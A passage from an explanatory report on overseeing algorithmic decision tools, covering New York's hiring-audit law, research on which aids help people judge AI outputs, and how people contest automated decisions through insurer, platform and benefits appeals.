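A ratio of 1 means equal rates, which is the demographic parity rule from the comprehension tests. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

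For a tool that gives scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women do so, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.67. This ratio can be misleading if the employer sets its threshold elsewhere. Equal numbers of men and women might score above the median while men take almost all of the top 5%, and an employer that interviews only the top 5% would interview very few women. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool chose the people best suited to the job.

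In the interview example, the tool recommends 30% of each sex, so its impact ratio is 1. The recruiters then interview 33% of the men and 24% of the women, a ratio of 0.73. An audit of the tool's recommendations would not detect this, because the employer doesn't have to report how its recruiters override them. An audit may also pool data from several employers whose staff use the same tool in different ways.

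Human involvement can exempt a tool from the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one consideration among many can conclude that the tool needs no audit, even though those recruiters could override scores more often for some groups than for others.

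Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest may still have complied with the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the legal definition. Employers make that decision themselves and don't have to publish it, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law. The few published audits are also poor evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results have the most reason not to publish them.

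In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied on complaints and had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists, and when the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

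## Which aids help people judge an output well?

Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment with recruiters and bankers suggests that knowing about a tool's flaws doesn't necessarily change what people do with its outputs. Agencies can also offer explanations, confidence figures, forced pauses, second readers or training. The best of these aids would help people tell right outputs from wrong ones, but many only make people more or less likely to follow any output, whether it is right or wrong.

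### Better results without better judgement

In the 2026 experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants relied on it appropriately in 61.8% of trials when they saw only its overall recommendation. The figure was 63.1% when they also saw separate advice for each type of data, 63.9% when they saw explanations instead, and 66.9% when they saw both.

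Participants had become more willing to follow the AI, but no better at telling when it was wrong. Participants who copied the AI every time would have scored 75%. At that accuracy, if people become 10 percentage points more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong, they make 7.5 more correct decisions and 2.5 more mistakes over 100 such trials. The net gain of 5 is about as large as the whole improvement in the experiment.

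The same change would do harm where most outputs are wrong. In the example of a thousand claims, 95 of the 135 flags are wrong. If an aid made reviewers 10 percentage points more likely to accept any flag, they would stop four more frauds but refuse nine or ten more honest claimants.

### Explanations

The most common kind of explanation is a feature list, which names the inputs that raised or lowered a score. For a flagged benefit claim, the list might show that a recent change of address counted heavily. An example-based explanation shows similar past claims and how they turned out. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the output, such as two more years at the same address. Each could help a caseworker spot a mistake, for instance if she knows the claimant never moved.

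On average, adding an explanation to an AI's advice improves people's performance very little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on tasks in which people chose between given options. People who had the advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without any help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the advice alone. The second difference would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

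Even that may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. It was 0.11 for feature lists, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag measured overall performance, so a small average gain could combine a larger benefit when the advice was right with a loss when it was wrong.

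Other experiments suggest that this happens. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) used tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, so that people couldn't improve much just by copying. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) summarise this line of research in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Explanations did not help people more than the AI's predictions alone. With explanations, people followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, even if humans had written the explanations. When the AI was wrong, they did worse than people working alone.

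Explanations can mislead professionals too. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. An explanation can make a bad recommendation look well considered, especially if it can be read without much thought.

### Simple models that people can see

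Instead of explaining a complicated model, an agency can use a simple one and show people how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who predicted the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw a model that used only two facts about each apartment. It had the form

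$$\text{price}=a+b\times\text{bathrooms}+c\times\text{square feet}$$

and the others saw one that used eight. Half of the participants with each model saw the actual numbers in the formula, and half saw only the prediction. Both models gave the same predictions for every apartment in the test, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

People who saw the two-factor formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow the model's predictions more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped them.

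In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, the last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high, presumably because it added the same amount for every bathroom. People who could see the model's formula corrected these mistakes less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted participants from the odd layout, so in their fourth experiment they showed some people a note saying the layout was unusual. Among those people, the harm from seeing the formula almost disappeared.

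A note like this is promising because it directs attention to the cases where the tool is most likely to fail. However, it only brought people who could see the formula up to the level of the others. An agency would also need a way to recognise unusual cases, and an error such as a wrong address in a benefit record may look ordinary.

The closest field evidence comes from the Wisconsin bail trial, where a printout that included the criminal history behind the scores did not clearly improve the judge's decisions. But the trial compared giving the judge the whole printout with giving no printout, so it doesn't show what the judge would have done with scores alone.

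### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations often failed to help people in earlier experiments because checking them took as much work as doing the task. In a reading comprehension test, for example, participants still have to read the passage to check the AI's written reasoning, while accepting its answer takes no effort.

People will check, on this account, when the expected benefit is greater than the effort. In a simplified version, a person checks if

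$$\text{cost of checking}<P(\text{output is wrong})\times\text{value of avoiding the mistake}$$

Suppose a caseworker thinks that one output in five is wrong and would spend 30 minutes to avoid a mistake. A check that reliably reveals errors is then worth up to six minutes to her. If redoing the assessment takes ten minutes and checking the explanation takes nine, she will accept the output without checking it. If checking the explanation takes only two minutes, she will do it. If she thinks that only one output in 50 is wrong, a check is worth at most 36 seconds to her, so she will skip even the two-minute check.

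Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, explanations made people accept fewer wrong answers. The benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right, which suggests that they had been saving effort rather than blindly trusting the AI.

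These experiments are good evidence that explanations *can* help people reject wrong outputs. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can follow a suggested route and see whether it runs into a wall. A caseworker can't use a fraud score's explanation to check in the same way whether a claimant is honest. A list of the records behind the score could still save her time if it let her ring the claimant to confirm an address instead of searching several databases.

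*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone because they can make people more confident and make the AI seem more useful without helping people verify its answer. Some checks are easy but unreliable, such as reading cited passages, which misled doctors in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment.

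### The warnings Wisconsin requires

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but required written cautions in the reports that contain them. The cautions cover the maker's refusal to disclose how the tool weighs its factors, the fact that no study had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and questions about whether such tools overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. They also state that tools need continual monitoring as populations change. The court ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

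These cautions are sensible for a judge to know, but she can't tell from them which scores are wrong. If she reads that COMPAS lacks local validation, she has a reason to give less weight to every score, including the accurate ones. Even the caution about minority offenders doesn't include how large the error might be or in which cases to expect it.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. Almost 900 Americans with jury experience judged real past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions, and participants became no better at identifying who would reoffend. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings, feedback and payment for accuracy, participants followed the advice less, but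 mainly when the advice was closer to the truth.

The participants were laypeople, and judges might make better use of the same cautions. But judges see identical text in every report, so they have little reason to read it closely after the first few. A warning also didn't reliably help the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment.

### Showing how uncertain an output is

A confidence figure varies from case to case, so unlike a general warning, it could help a reviewer choose which claims to check. Suppose she has time to check only 45 of the 135 flagged claims and recognizes 70% of the wrong flags she checks. If she picks claims at random, about 32 of the 45 flags will be wrong, and she will clear about 22 honest claimants. If she checks the 45 flags with the lowest confidence instead, and 40 of them are wrong, she will clear 28. The figure won't help her find mistakes about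 which the tool is highly confident.

Results with real people are less encouraging. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) report in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that showing people an AI's confidence helped the two together outperform whichever was better alone. In the X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists became less accurate after seeing an uncertain prediction, when ideally they would have relied on their own reading. Seeing a range instead of a single figure did not change the decisions of American court professionals.

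A score can also be uncertain because the developer could reasonably have built a different model. Models that are about equally accurate overall can give the same person different scores, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied whether this affects real decisions at a selective American university. They built two models to predict admission, one trained on applicants from the previous year and the other on applicants from the previous two years. The models were similarly accurate but put 73% of applicants in different deciles.

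For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 cycle, the researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores to show to admissions officers. The officers did not see the other score. The experiment therefore tests whether an arbitrary difference in scores changes decisions, not whether telling people about that difference improves their decisions.

Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions hardly depended on which score the officers saw, and that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so a one-point increase, which the data don't rule out, would raise their chances by about a quarter. That would matter a great deal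 to an applicant.

Larger disagreements between the models did not consistently produce larger effects, which supports the researchers' conclusion. The officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have used them but sensibly ignored small differences. They also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files needed attention and set no threshold for admission. In an office where a score of 7 triggers an investigation and a score of 6 doesn't, the same arbitrary difference could determine whether a case is investigated.

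### Deciding first, or having to wait

Another approach is to change when people see an output. A caseworker could record her own assessment before seeing the tool's score, or the advice could appear only after a delay. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing functions* because they are meant to make people think before they accept an answer.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test, using a task about the nutritional content of meals. As Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise it, forcing people to think made them accept fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An agency that asks its staff which design they prefer may therefore choose a less effective one.

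By the break-even rule for reviewers, rejecting more advice, both correct and incorrect, helps if the tool is often wrong, as with the fraud flags, and can hurt if the tool is nearly always right. Rejecting more of both therefore doesn't by itself show better judgement.

The apartment experiments are a further hint that deciding first can help. In the third experiment, participants predicted each price before they saw the model, and those who could see its formula corrected its large mistakes better than similar participants had in the first two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people noticed the strange layouts because they had looked at the apartment before the formula. But these were separate experiments, so something else may have differed.

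People who decide before seeing an algorithm's advice can still be misled by it. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, doctors answered first and still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the language model was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice before answering, so it can't show how much answering first helped.

The EDPS recommends that auditors consider this order of work, and suggests that recording a prior decision would help to reveal automation bias in tasks that aren't urgent. Even if decisions don't improve, an agency that has the first and final answers, and later learns the truth, can count how often staff changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the tool's output, and how often they did the reverse. But staff have to assess every case themselves, which takes up much of the time that the tool was supposed to save.

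### Two readers

The *four-eyes principle* requires a second person to check an important decision. According to the EDPS, the second person can either review the first person's decision or assess the case without knowing that decision. A separate assessment protects better against bias from the first judgement, while a review gives more opportunity for reflection.

The benefit also depends on what happens when the readers disagree. Suppose each reader overturns 70% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent. For the 135 flagged claims, the expected results are:

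| When a flag is overturned | Wrong flags overturned (of 95) | Right flags overturned (of 40) | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader objects, with no second reader | 66.5 | 4 | 32.5 |
| Either of two readers objects | 86.5 | 7.6 | 16.1 |
| Both readers object | 46.6 | 0.4 | 48.8 |

Adding a second reader halves the remaining mistakes if one objection is enough, but leaves more mistakes than a single reader would if both must object. Requiring both to object makes more sense where errors are rare. Among the 865 unflagged claims, it would leave about 14 mistakes, compared with 88.5 for a single reader, though the tool alone makes still fewer, at 10.

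A second reader also takes time from other cases. If the office can make only 45 checks, one reader per case would clear about 22 honest claimants. Assigning two readers to half as many cases would clear about 14, even under the rule that one objection is enough. Two readers are most useful when the office has time to check every case once.

The calculation is optimistic because readers who consult the same records will tend to miss the same errors. A second reader with another source of information would probably catch more errors than one who rereads the file. The EDPS recommends second readers for high-stakes work, but it bases this on general reasoning about redundancy, not on a trial with algorithmic outputs.

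### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security uses Threat Image Projection to keep screeners alert. As the EDPS describes it, the system inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they caught them. A benefits office could add invented claims with known errors to a reviewer's queue in the same way.

Planted errors make errors less rare, which should give reviewers more reason to keep looking. They also allow the agency to measure a reviewer's hit rate, the share of errors she catches, which it usually can't do. If she catches 35 of 50 planted errors, her hit rate is about 70%, with a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. The agency must also include invented claims with correct outputs to measure her false-alarm rate.

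If the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, the office would overestimate its reviewers, since difficulty matters as much here as it did in Edakoth and colleagues' face recognition experiment. The office would also have to make sure that no invented claim led to a payment or an investigation.

Airports' use of the method shows that it is workable, but not that it would improve decisions about people. Screeners can recognise a weapon on an X-ray by its shape, but a reviewer may have to talk to a claimant to discover that a refusal of benefits was unjust.

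### Feedback

People can hardly learn when to trust a tool if they never find out whether it was right. Yet only 10 of the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study had a single session and no practice, and that the median number of cases was 30.

They reanalysed the results according to whether people received feedback and explanations. The figures show the difference in performance, in standard deviations, between a person and an AI working together and whichever of the two did better alone.

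| | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies, no feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All studies, feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The pattern makes sense because feedback lets people learn which explanations accompany mistakes. But the last estimate rests on only 24 results and is compatible with no benefit. None of the studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so studies with and without it may have differed in other ways. The analysis measures overall performance, so it doesn't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong advice.

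Feedback at work is slower and, because of the selective labels problem, less complete. If an office tells its staff only about overrides that favoured the affected person and then failed, they will learn to be harsher. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder.

Some organisations could give better feedback. For example, an employer could show managers how long their hires stayed, comparing people hired against a test's advice with people hired on its advice. This would still leave out rejected applicants. No field experiment seems to have tested whether feedback about past overrides improves later ones.

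### Training and time

Training can cover what a tool measures, where it fails and what staff may do about it. The EDPS reports that judges and police officers in Spain's Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool for assessing the risk of partner violence. The EDPS recommends showing staff examples of wrong outputs, and cites research in which experiencing failures directly during training reduced automation bias.

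The effect of showing people a tool's failures depends on what they learn from them. If they learn that the tool makes errors when a family's records are missing, they can check for missing records. But they may reject the tool's good advice too if they learn only that it makes mistakes, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. Training should therefore include cases where the tool was right and the person would have been wrong.

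A general course may not be enough to help people judge an AI's output well. The doctors in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues had all taken one, but errors in the AI's advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

A lighter caseload helps by giving people time to use the skill they already have. In the example of a thousand claims, each extra working day would let the reviewer clear about 22 more honest claimants, though she would also wrongly clear about one fraudulent one. By Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning, spare time also makes each check less of a burden, so she should be less inclined to accept an output without reading it.

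According to a 2017 paper on automation bias in aviation and similar work, cited by the EDPS, time pressure makes people less likely to look for evidence against a computer's answer. This supports giving reviewers more time, but the paper isn't a test of smaller caseloads in a court or benefits office. Staff might also spend the extra time on paperwork, particularly if their manager still judges them by the number of cases they close.

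Wang and Baiocchi's warning about repeated use also applies to these aids. Most studies of them are too short to show whether the benefits last, and people may stop paying attention to a note after seeing it many times.

### The aids compared

| Aid | Effect on correct outputs | Effect on wrong outputs | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists, examples and counterfactuals | People often accept more | People often accept more of these too | Low to moderate; reading time | Many laboratory experiments; little average gain |
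| Simple model with visible formula | No clear change | People corrected large errors less | Low | Large laboratory experiments with laypeople |
| Explanation that makes checking quick | Unclear | People accept fewer | Depends on whether a quick check exists | Good for mazes; untested in agencies |
| Note on unusual cases | Unclear | Removed the harm from a visible formula | Low, if software can recognise them | One laboratory experiment |
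| General warnings | Strong warnings can make people reject good advice | No clear improvement | Very low | Laboratory experiments with laypeople and professionals |
| Confidence figures or ranges | Mixed | Little sign of improvement | Low | Experiments, some with professionals; no field trial of the display |
| Deciding first or waiting | People may accept fewer | People accept fewer | Time on every case | Laboratory experiments |
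| Second independent reader | Depends on the rule for disagreements | Should catch more if one objection is enough | Up to double the staff time | Mainly reasoning; no field trial with algorithmic outputs |
| Planted errors | Unknown | Should keep reviewers alert and measure their hit rate | Moderate; needs realistic cases | In use at airports; untested for decisions about people |
| Feedback on outcomes | Unknown | Unknown; overall results may improve | Moderate; needs reliable outcomes | Comparisons between laboratory studies |
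| Training on failures | May cause excessive distrust | May reduce automation bias | Staff time | Limited; no field trial in courts or agencies |
| Lighter caseload | A few more wrongly overturned, as staff check more | Should catch more | High; more staff or fewer cases | Plausible, but no field trial in courts or agencies |

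## How do people contest automated decisions, and with what result?

*Contestation* is an affected person's challenge to a decision, through an objection, request for review, appeal or lawsuit. It can correct mistakes that operators and reviewers have missed, but only if the challenge reaches someone who can change the result.

### Where challenges fail

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government's 2019 consultation on AI ethics. The submissions describe contesting a decision as a series of steps in which a person learns that there is a decision and a way to challenge it, gets an explanation, asks for a review, someone carries it out, and the person receives the new decision. Most submissions came from companies and academics, so they are better evidence of what experts want than of what claimants experience.

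People can drop out at about six steps, counting the search for grounds to challenge the decision as a separate step. If four in five people with a good case got past each step, only about a quarter would obtain a remedy.

The first obstacle to contesting an automated decision is not knowing about the decision or the right to appeal. A refused claimant gets a letter, but a job applicant may never learn that software ranked her too low for anyone to read her CV. Others know about the decision but not that they can appeal. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews social media platforms' decisions, complains that platforms are making the right to use such bodies "Europe's best-kept-secret". The Centre has an interest in attracting cases, but EU law does require platforms to make this route easy to find.

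An explanation may not be enough to contest a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but has no evidence, because she can't check the data behind the score, try different inputs or compare herself with similar people.

A person contesting a decision also needs a ground that the reviewer will accept, such as a wrong fact or a misapplied rule. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends letting people raise anything relevant to the legal test, even if the program didn't take it into account. A disability claimant who has to prove medical necessity could then bring evidence that the program never scored. Discrimination is harder to prove because one person can't see how everyone else's case was decided. Several of the Australian submissions therefore called for group claims, and for advocates who could act for people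 without the means to complain.

Applicants can sometimes test a program themselves by changing an input and seeing whether the output changes. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an American government lawsuit over software that rejected older applicants. According to the government's complaint, one rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. At present, few defendants or borrowers could run such a test. Stewart proposes a right to do so, without the organisation having to disclose how its model works.

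Stewart also coded 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended.

| Evidence the challengers obtained | Cases that had ended | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 51 | 45 (88%) |
| Partial | 58 | 56 (97%) |
| None | 11 | 1 (9%) |

Stewart acknowledges that the contrast doesn't prove that evidence wins cases. Strong cases are more likely to attract lawyers who can obtain evidence, and only 11 cases without evidence had ended. Stewart coded all the cases alone and classed evidence as at least partial if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with a strong case can do that more easily, so the measure of evidence partly reflects the strength of the case. The six cases lost despite full evidence were all against online platforms, which American law protects from many claims about the content they host, whatever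 evidence the challengers have.

Appealing a decision takes time and often money. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many had trouble finding out how to appeal, and some never got an answer. Going to court is slower and more expensive, and a person who has just lost a benefit may be busy trying to find money for rent.

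A contested decision can go back to the organisation that made it, for *internal review*, or to a tribunal, ombudsman or court, for *external review*. Internal reviewers can correct a mistake quickly, but they may work from the same faulty record as the program. External reviewers are more independent but usually slower, and they may depend on the organisation for documents.

Even a successful challenge may not lead to a remedy. Stewart's example is a credit bureau that admits an error but never updates the record. And a correction may help only the person who complained, even if the same fault affected thousands of others.

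### What a right to contest can contain

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, sort rights to contest by two questions: whether the law fixes the details in advance, and whether it gives people grounds for winning as well as a procedure. As *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) explains, a "contestation rule" sets out matters such as notice and deadlines, while a "contestation standard" only establishes the right and leaves the details to later decision-makers. For a benefits office, the four combinations might look like this:

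| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Claimants have 30 days to object, and the office has 60 days to reply | The same deadlines, and claimants win if their income was below a stated limit |
| Standard | Claimants may contest a decision | Claimants may contest a decision that treats them unfairly |

A rule, such as a deadline for replies, is easier to enforce than a standard because anybody can see when an office has broken it. But if the rule sets no grounds for accepting an objection, the office could reject every objection on time and still comply. A standard can adapt to new kinds of decisions, but it may let the organisation defending its decision choose the procedure. The right to contest in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, leaves much of the procedure open.

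Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run American public health coverage mainly for older people, comes closer to having a rule that gives patients grounds for appeal. Insurers must apply the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, and if an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Patients don't have to file again, so there is one less point at which they might give up.

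### Recourse and a refused loan

Someone who has been refused can also accept the decision and try to get a better one next time. *Recourse* means the changes a person could make to get a different decision. A counterfactual explanation can identify such a change, for example having $4,000 less debt. Ji traces this approach to a 2018 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026). In 2019, Ustun, Spangher and Liu limited the changes to things a person can control.

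Finding the best change is an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{a\in A(x)}\ \text{cost}(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=\text{approve}$$

Here *x* is the applicant's current data, *a* is a change to it, *A(x)* is the set of changes she can feasibly make, and *f* is the lender's rule. The aim is to find the easiest change in *A(x)* that reverses the decision.

Suppose a lender approves loans for people who score at least 30 on this formula:

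$$\text{score}=\text{income}+3\times\text{years at address}-2\times\text{debt}$$

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of $40,000, two years at her address and a debt of $12,000 scores 40 + 6 − 24 = 22, so she needs eight more points.

| Change | Amount needed | How she could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | $8,000 more a year | Find a better-paid job |
| Less debt | $4,000 less | Repay $250 a month for 16 months |
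| Longer at her address | 2 years and 8 months more | Wait |

If she repays $250 a month and stays where she is, she gains points for both and qualifies after 11 months. This is the fastest of these options if she can't raise her income. If she would rather save money than time, she can wait 32 months at no extra cost. The "least costly" change therefore depends on her priorities, which the lender may not know.

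Later researchers added that the suggested changes have to be achievable and that one change can affect another. If the better-paid job requires her to move, her years at the address fall to zero and she loses six points, so she needs $14,000 more income instead of $8,000 more. The lender might also change its rule in the meantime. If it raises the pass mark to 32, she won't get the loan even after following the advice for 11 months.

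The main objection to recourse is that it assumes the decision was correct. Suppose $5,000 of the debt in the applicant's file belongs to another woman with the same name. The applicant's true score is 40 + 6 − 14 = 32, and she should already have the loan. Advising her to repay $4,000 would make her pay for the lender's mistake, when she needs her file corrected. Lyons and colleagues note that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish appeals, which address faulty data, from recourse, which applies when the decision was right.

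A lender's scoring rule may be wrong even if the data are right. A rule that adds three points for each year at an address penalises people who rent on short leases or have just left a violent partner, and may be a poor predictor of whether they will repay. Recourse means advising these applicants to stay at one address for longer, while contestation lets them argue that time at an address shouldn't count.

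Ji goes further, objecting that recourse starts from a fixed goal, such as credit or a university place, and leaves out how the person came to want it. The objection is fair for choosing a career but weaker for a loan, since a refused applicant usually does want the money.

Recourse can still be useful. The student borrowers who looked up their credit scores made fewer late payments, even though the scoring formula did not change. A counterfactual can also give someone grounds to challenge a decision. If changing only an applicant's sex would turn a refusal into an approval, she has good evidence of discrimination.

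### Appeals to health insurers

The best figures on how many people don't appeal come from Medicare Advantage, whose insurers require advance approval for many treatments. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

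These figures cover all denials, whether software or a person made them. They are evidence about how appeals work, not about the accuracy of algorithms. Of every 1,000 denials:

| What happened | Denials |
|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | 885 |
| The insurer overturned the denial on appeal | 93 |
| The insurer upheld the denial on appeal | 22 |

It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of denials are wrong, but the appeals show only what happened to 115 denials in 1,000. If *a* is the share of denials that people appeal, *r* is the share of appeals that succeed and *q* is the unknown share of the other denials that would also have been overturned, then

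$$\text{share of denials that review would overturn}=ar+(1-a)q$$

The first part is 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9%. The total is 9% if none of the other denials would have been overturned, and 98% if all of them would have been. It is 18% at *q* = 10% and 54% at *q* = 50%. The range is so wide that the appeals rule out very little.

We can guess that *q* is lower than *r*, because patients are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and a doctor willing to help. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. An insurer or regulator could estimate *q* by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

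The share of all denials that review would overturn is even more uncertain when patients appeal fewer of them. At the insurer Kaiser, patients appealed only 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, so reviewing every denial could overturn anywhere from about 1% to 99% of them. Kaiser's reversal rate was lower than other insurers', but that doesn't show that its original decisions were better.

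An overturned denial was not necessarily a mistake by the insurer. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. An insurer may also uphold a denial that was wrong. The calculation therefore measures what review would change, which only approximates error.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. Insurers in Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, overturned 47%, and those on the federal insurance marketplace overturned 43%. The automatic outside review in Medicare Advantage may explain part of the gap, since it gives insurers a reason to correct a decision before an independent reviewer sees it.

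The drop from 80.7% to 67% isn't evidence of a trend, because the 2025 figures cover only large insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted them by enrolment. Insurers also didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so even the rough limits possible for 2024 can't be calculated for 2025.

### Appeals to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account, first through the platform and then through an independent body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. The Commission doesn't separate automated decisions from human ones. It doesn't give the total number of decisions either, so we can't tell what share of decisions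 users appealed.

In the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates from platforms' own reports that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in response to 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. These rates don't show which platforms are more accurate, because platforms count complaints differently and receive different kinds. A shop may restore a listing as soon as the seller sends a missing certificate, while a dispute about hate speech requires judgement. Google Search, which had 17.8 million complaints, didn't report the outcomes.

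Platforms can also penalise people for complaining. Maynard counts about 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", over nine in ten of them at YouTube. The totals don't show how many suspensions were justified, though some complaints are surely abusive.

Users took only 14,989 disputes to independent bodies in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms had decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, but they probably lost many of these by not responding.

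Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how much this matters. If a platform doesn't send the content in question within 30 days, the Centre can decide for the user by default. From April 2025 to March 2026, its decisions were:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| For the user after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

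Users won 88% of all decisions but only 59% of those in which the Centre saw the content. The 59% figure is better evidence of mistakes, though it also includes disputes from people who wanted a platform to remove somebody else's post. When users challenged the removal of their own posts, the Centre overturned 52% of the decisions it could review.

A win by default may be worth little, because the Centre's decisions aren't binding and platforms don't consistently tell it whether they have carried them out. People with suspended accounts do especially badly. They submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but the Centre received enough content to review fewer than 150, and it sided with the user in about 35% of those. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, also identifies platforms' participation and information sharing as limits on the system.

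### Robodebt

In Australia, welfare recipients had to disprove debts that the government had calculated with a faulty method. From 2015 to 2019, a scheme later known as Robodebt compared people's benefit records with tax office records of their annual income. When the two didn't match, the welfare agency asked people to explain the difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce old payslips, the program often divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights.

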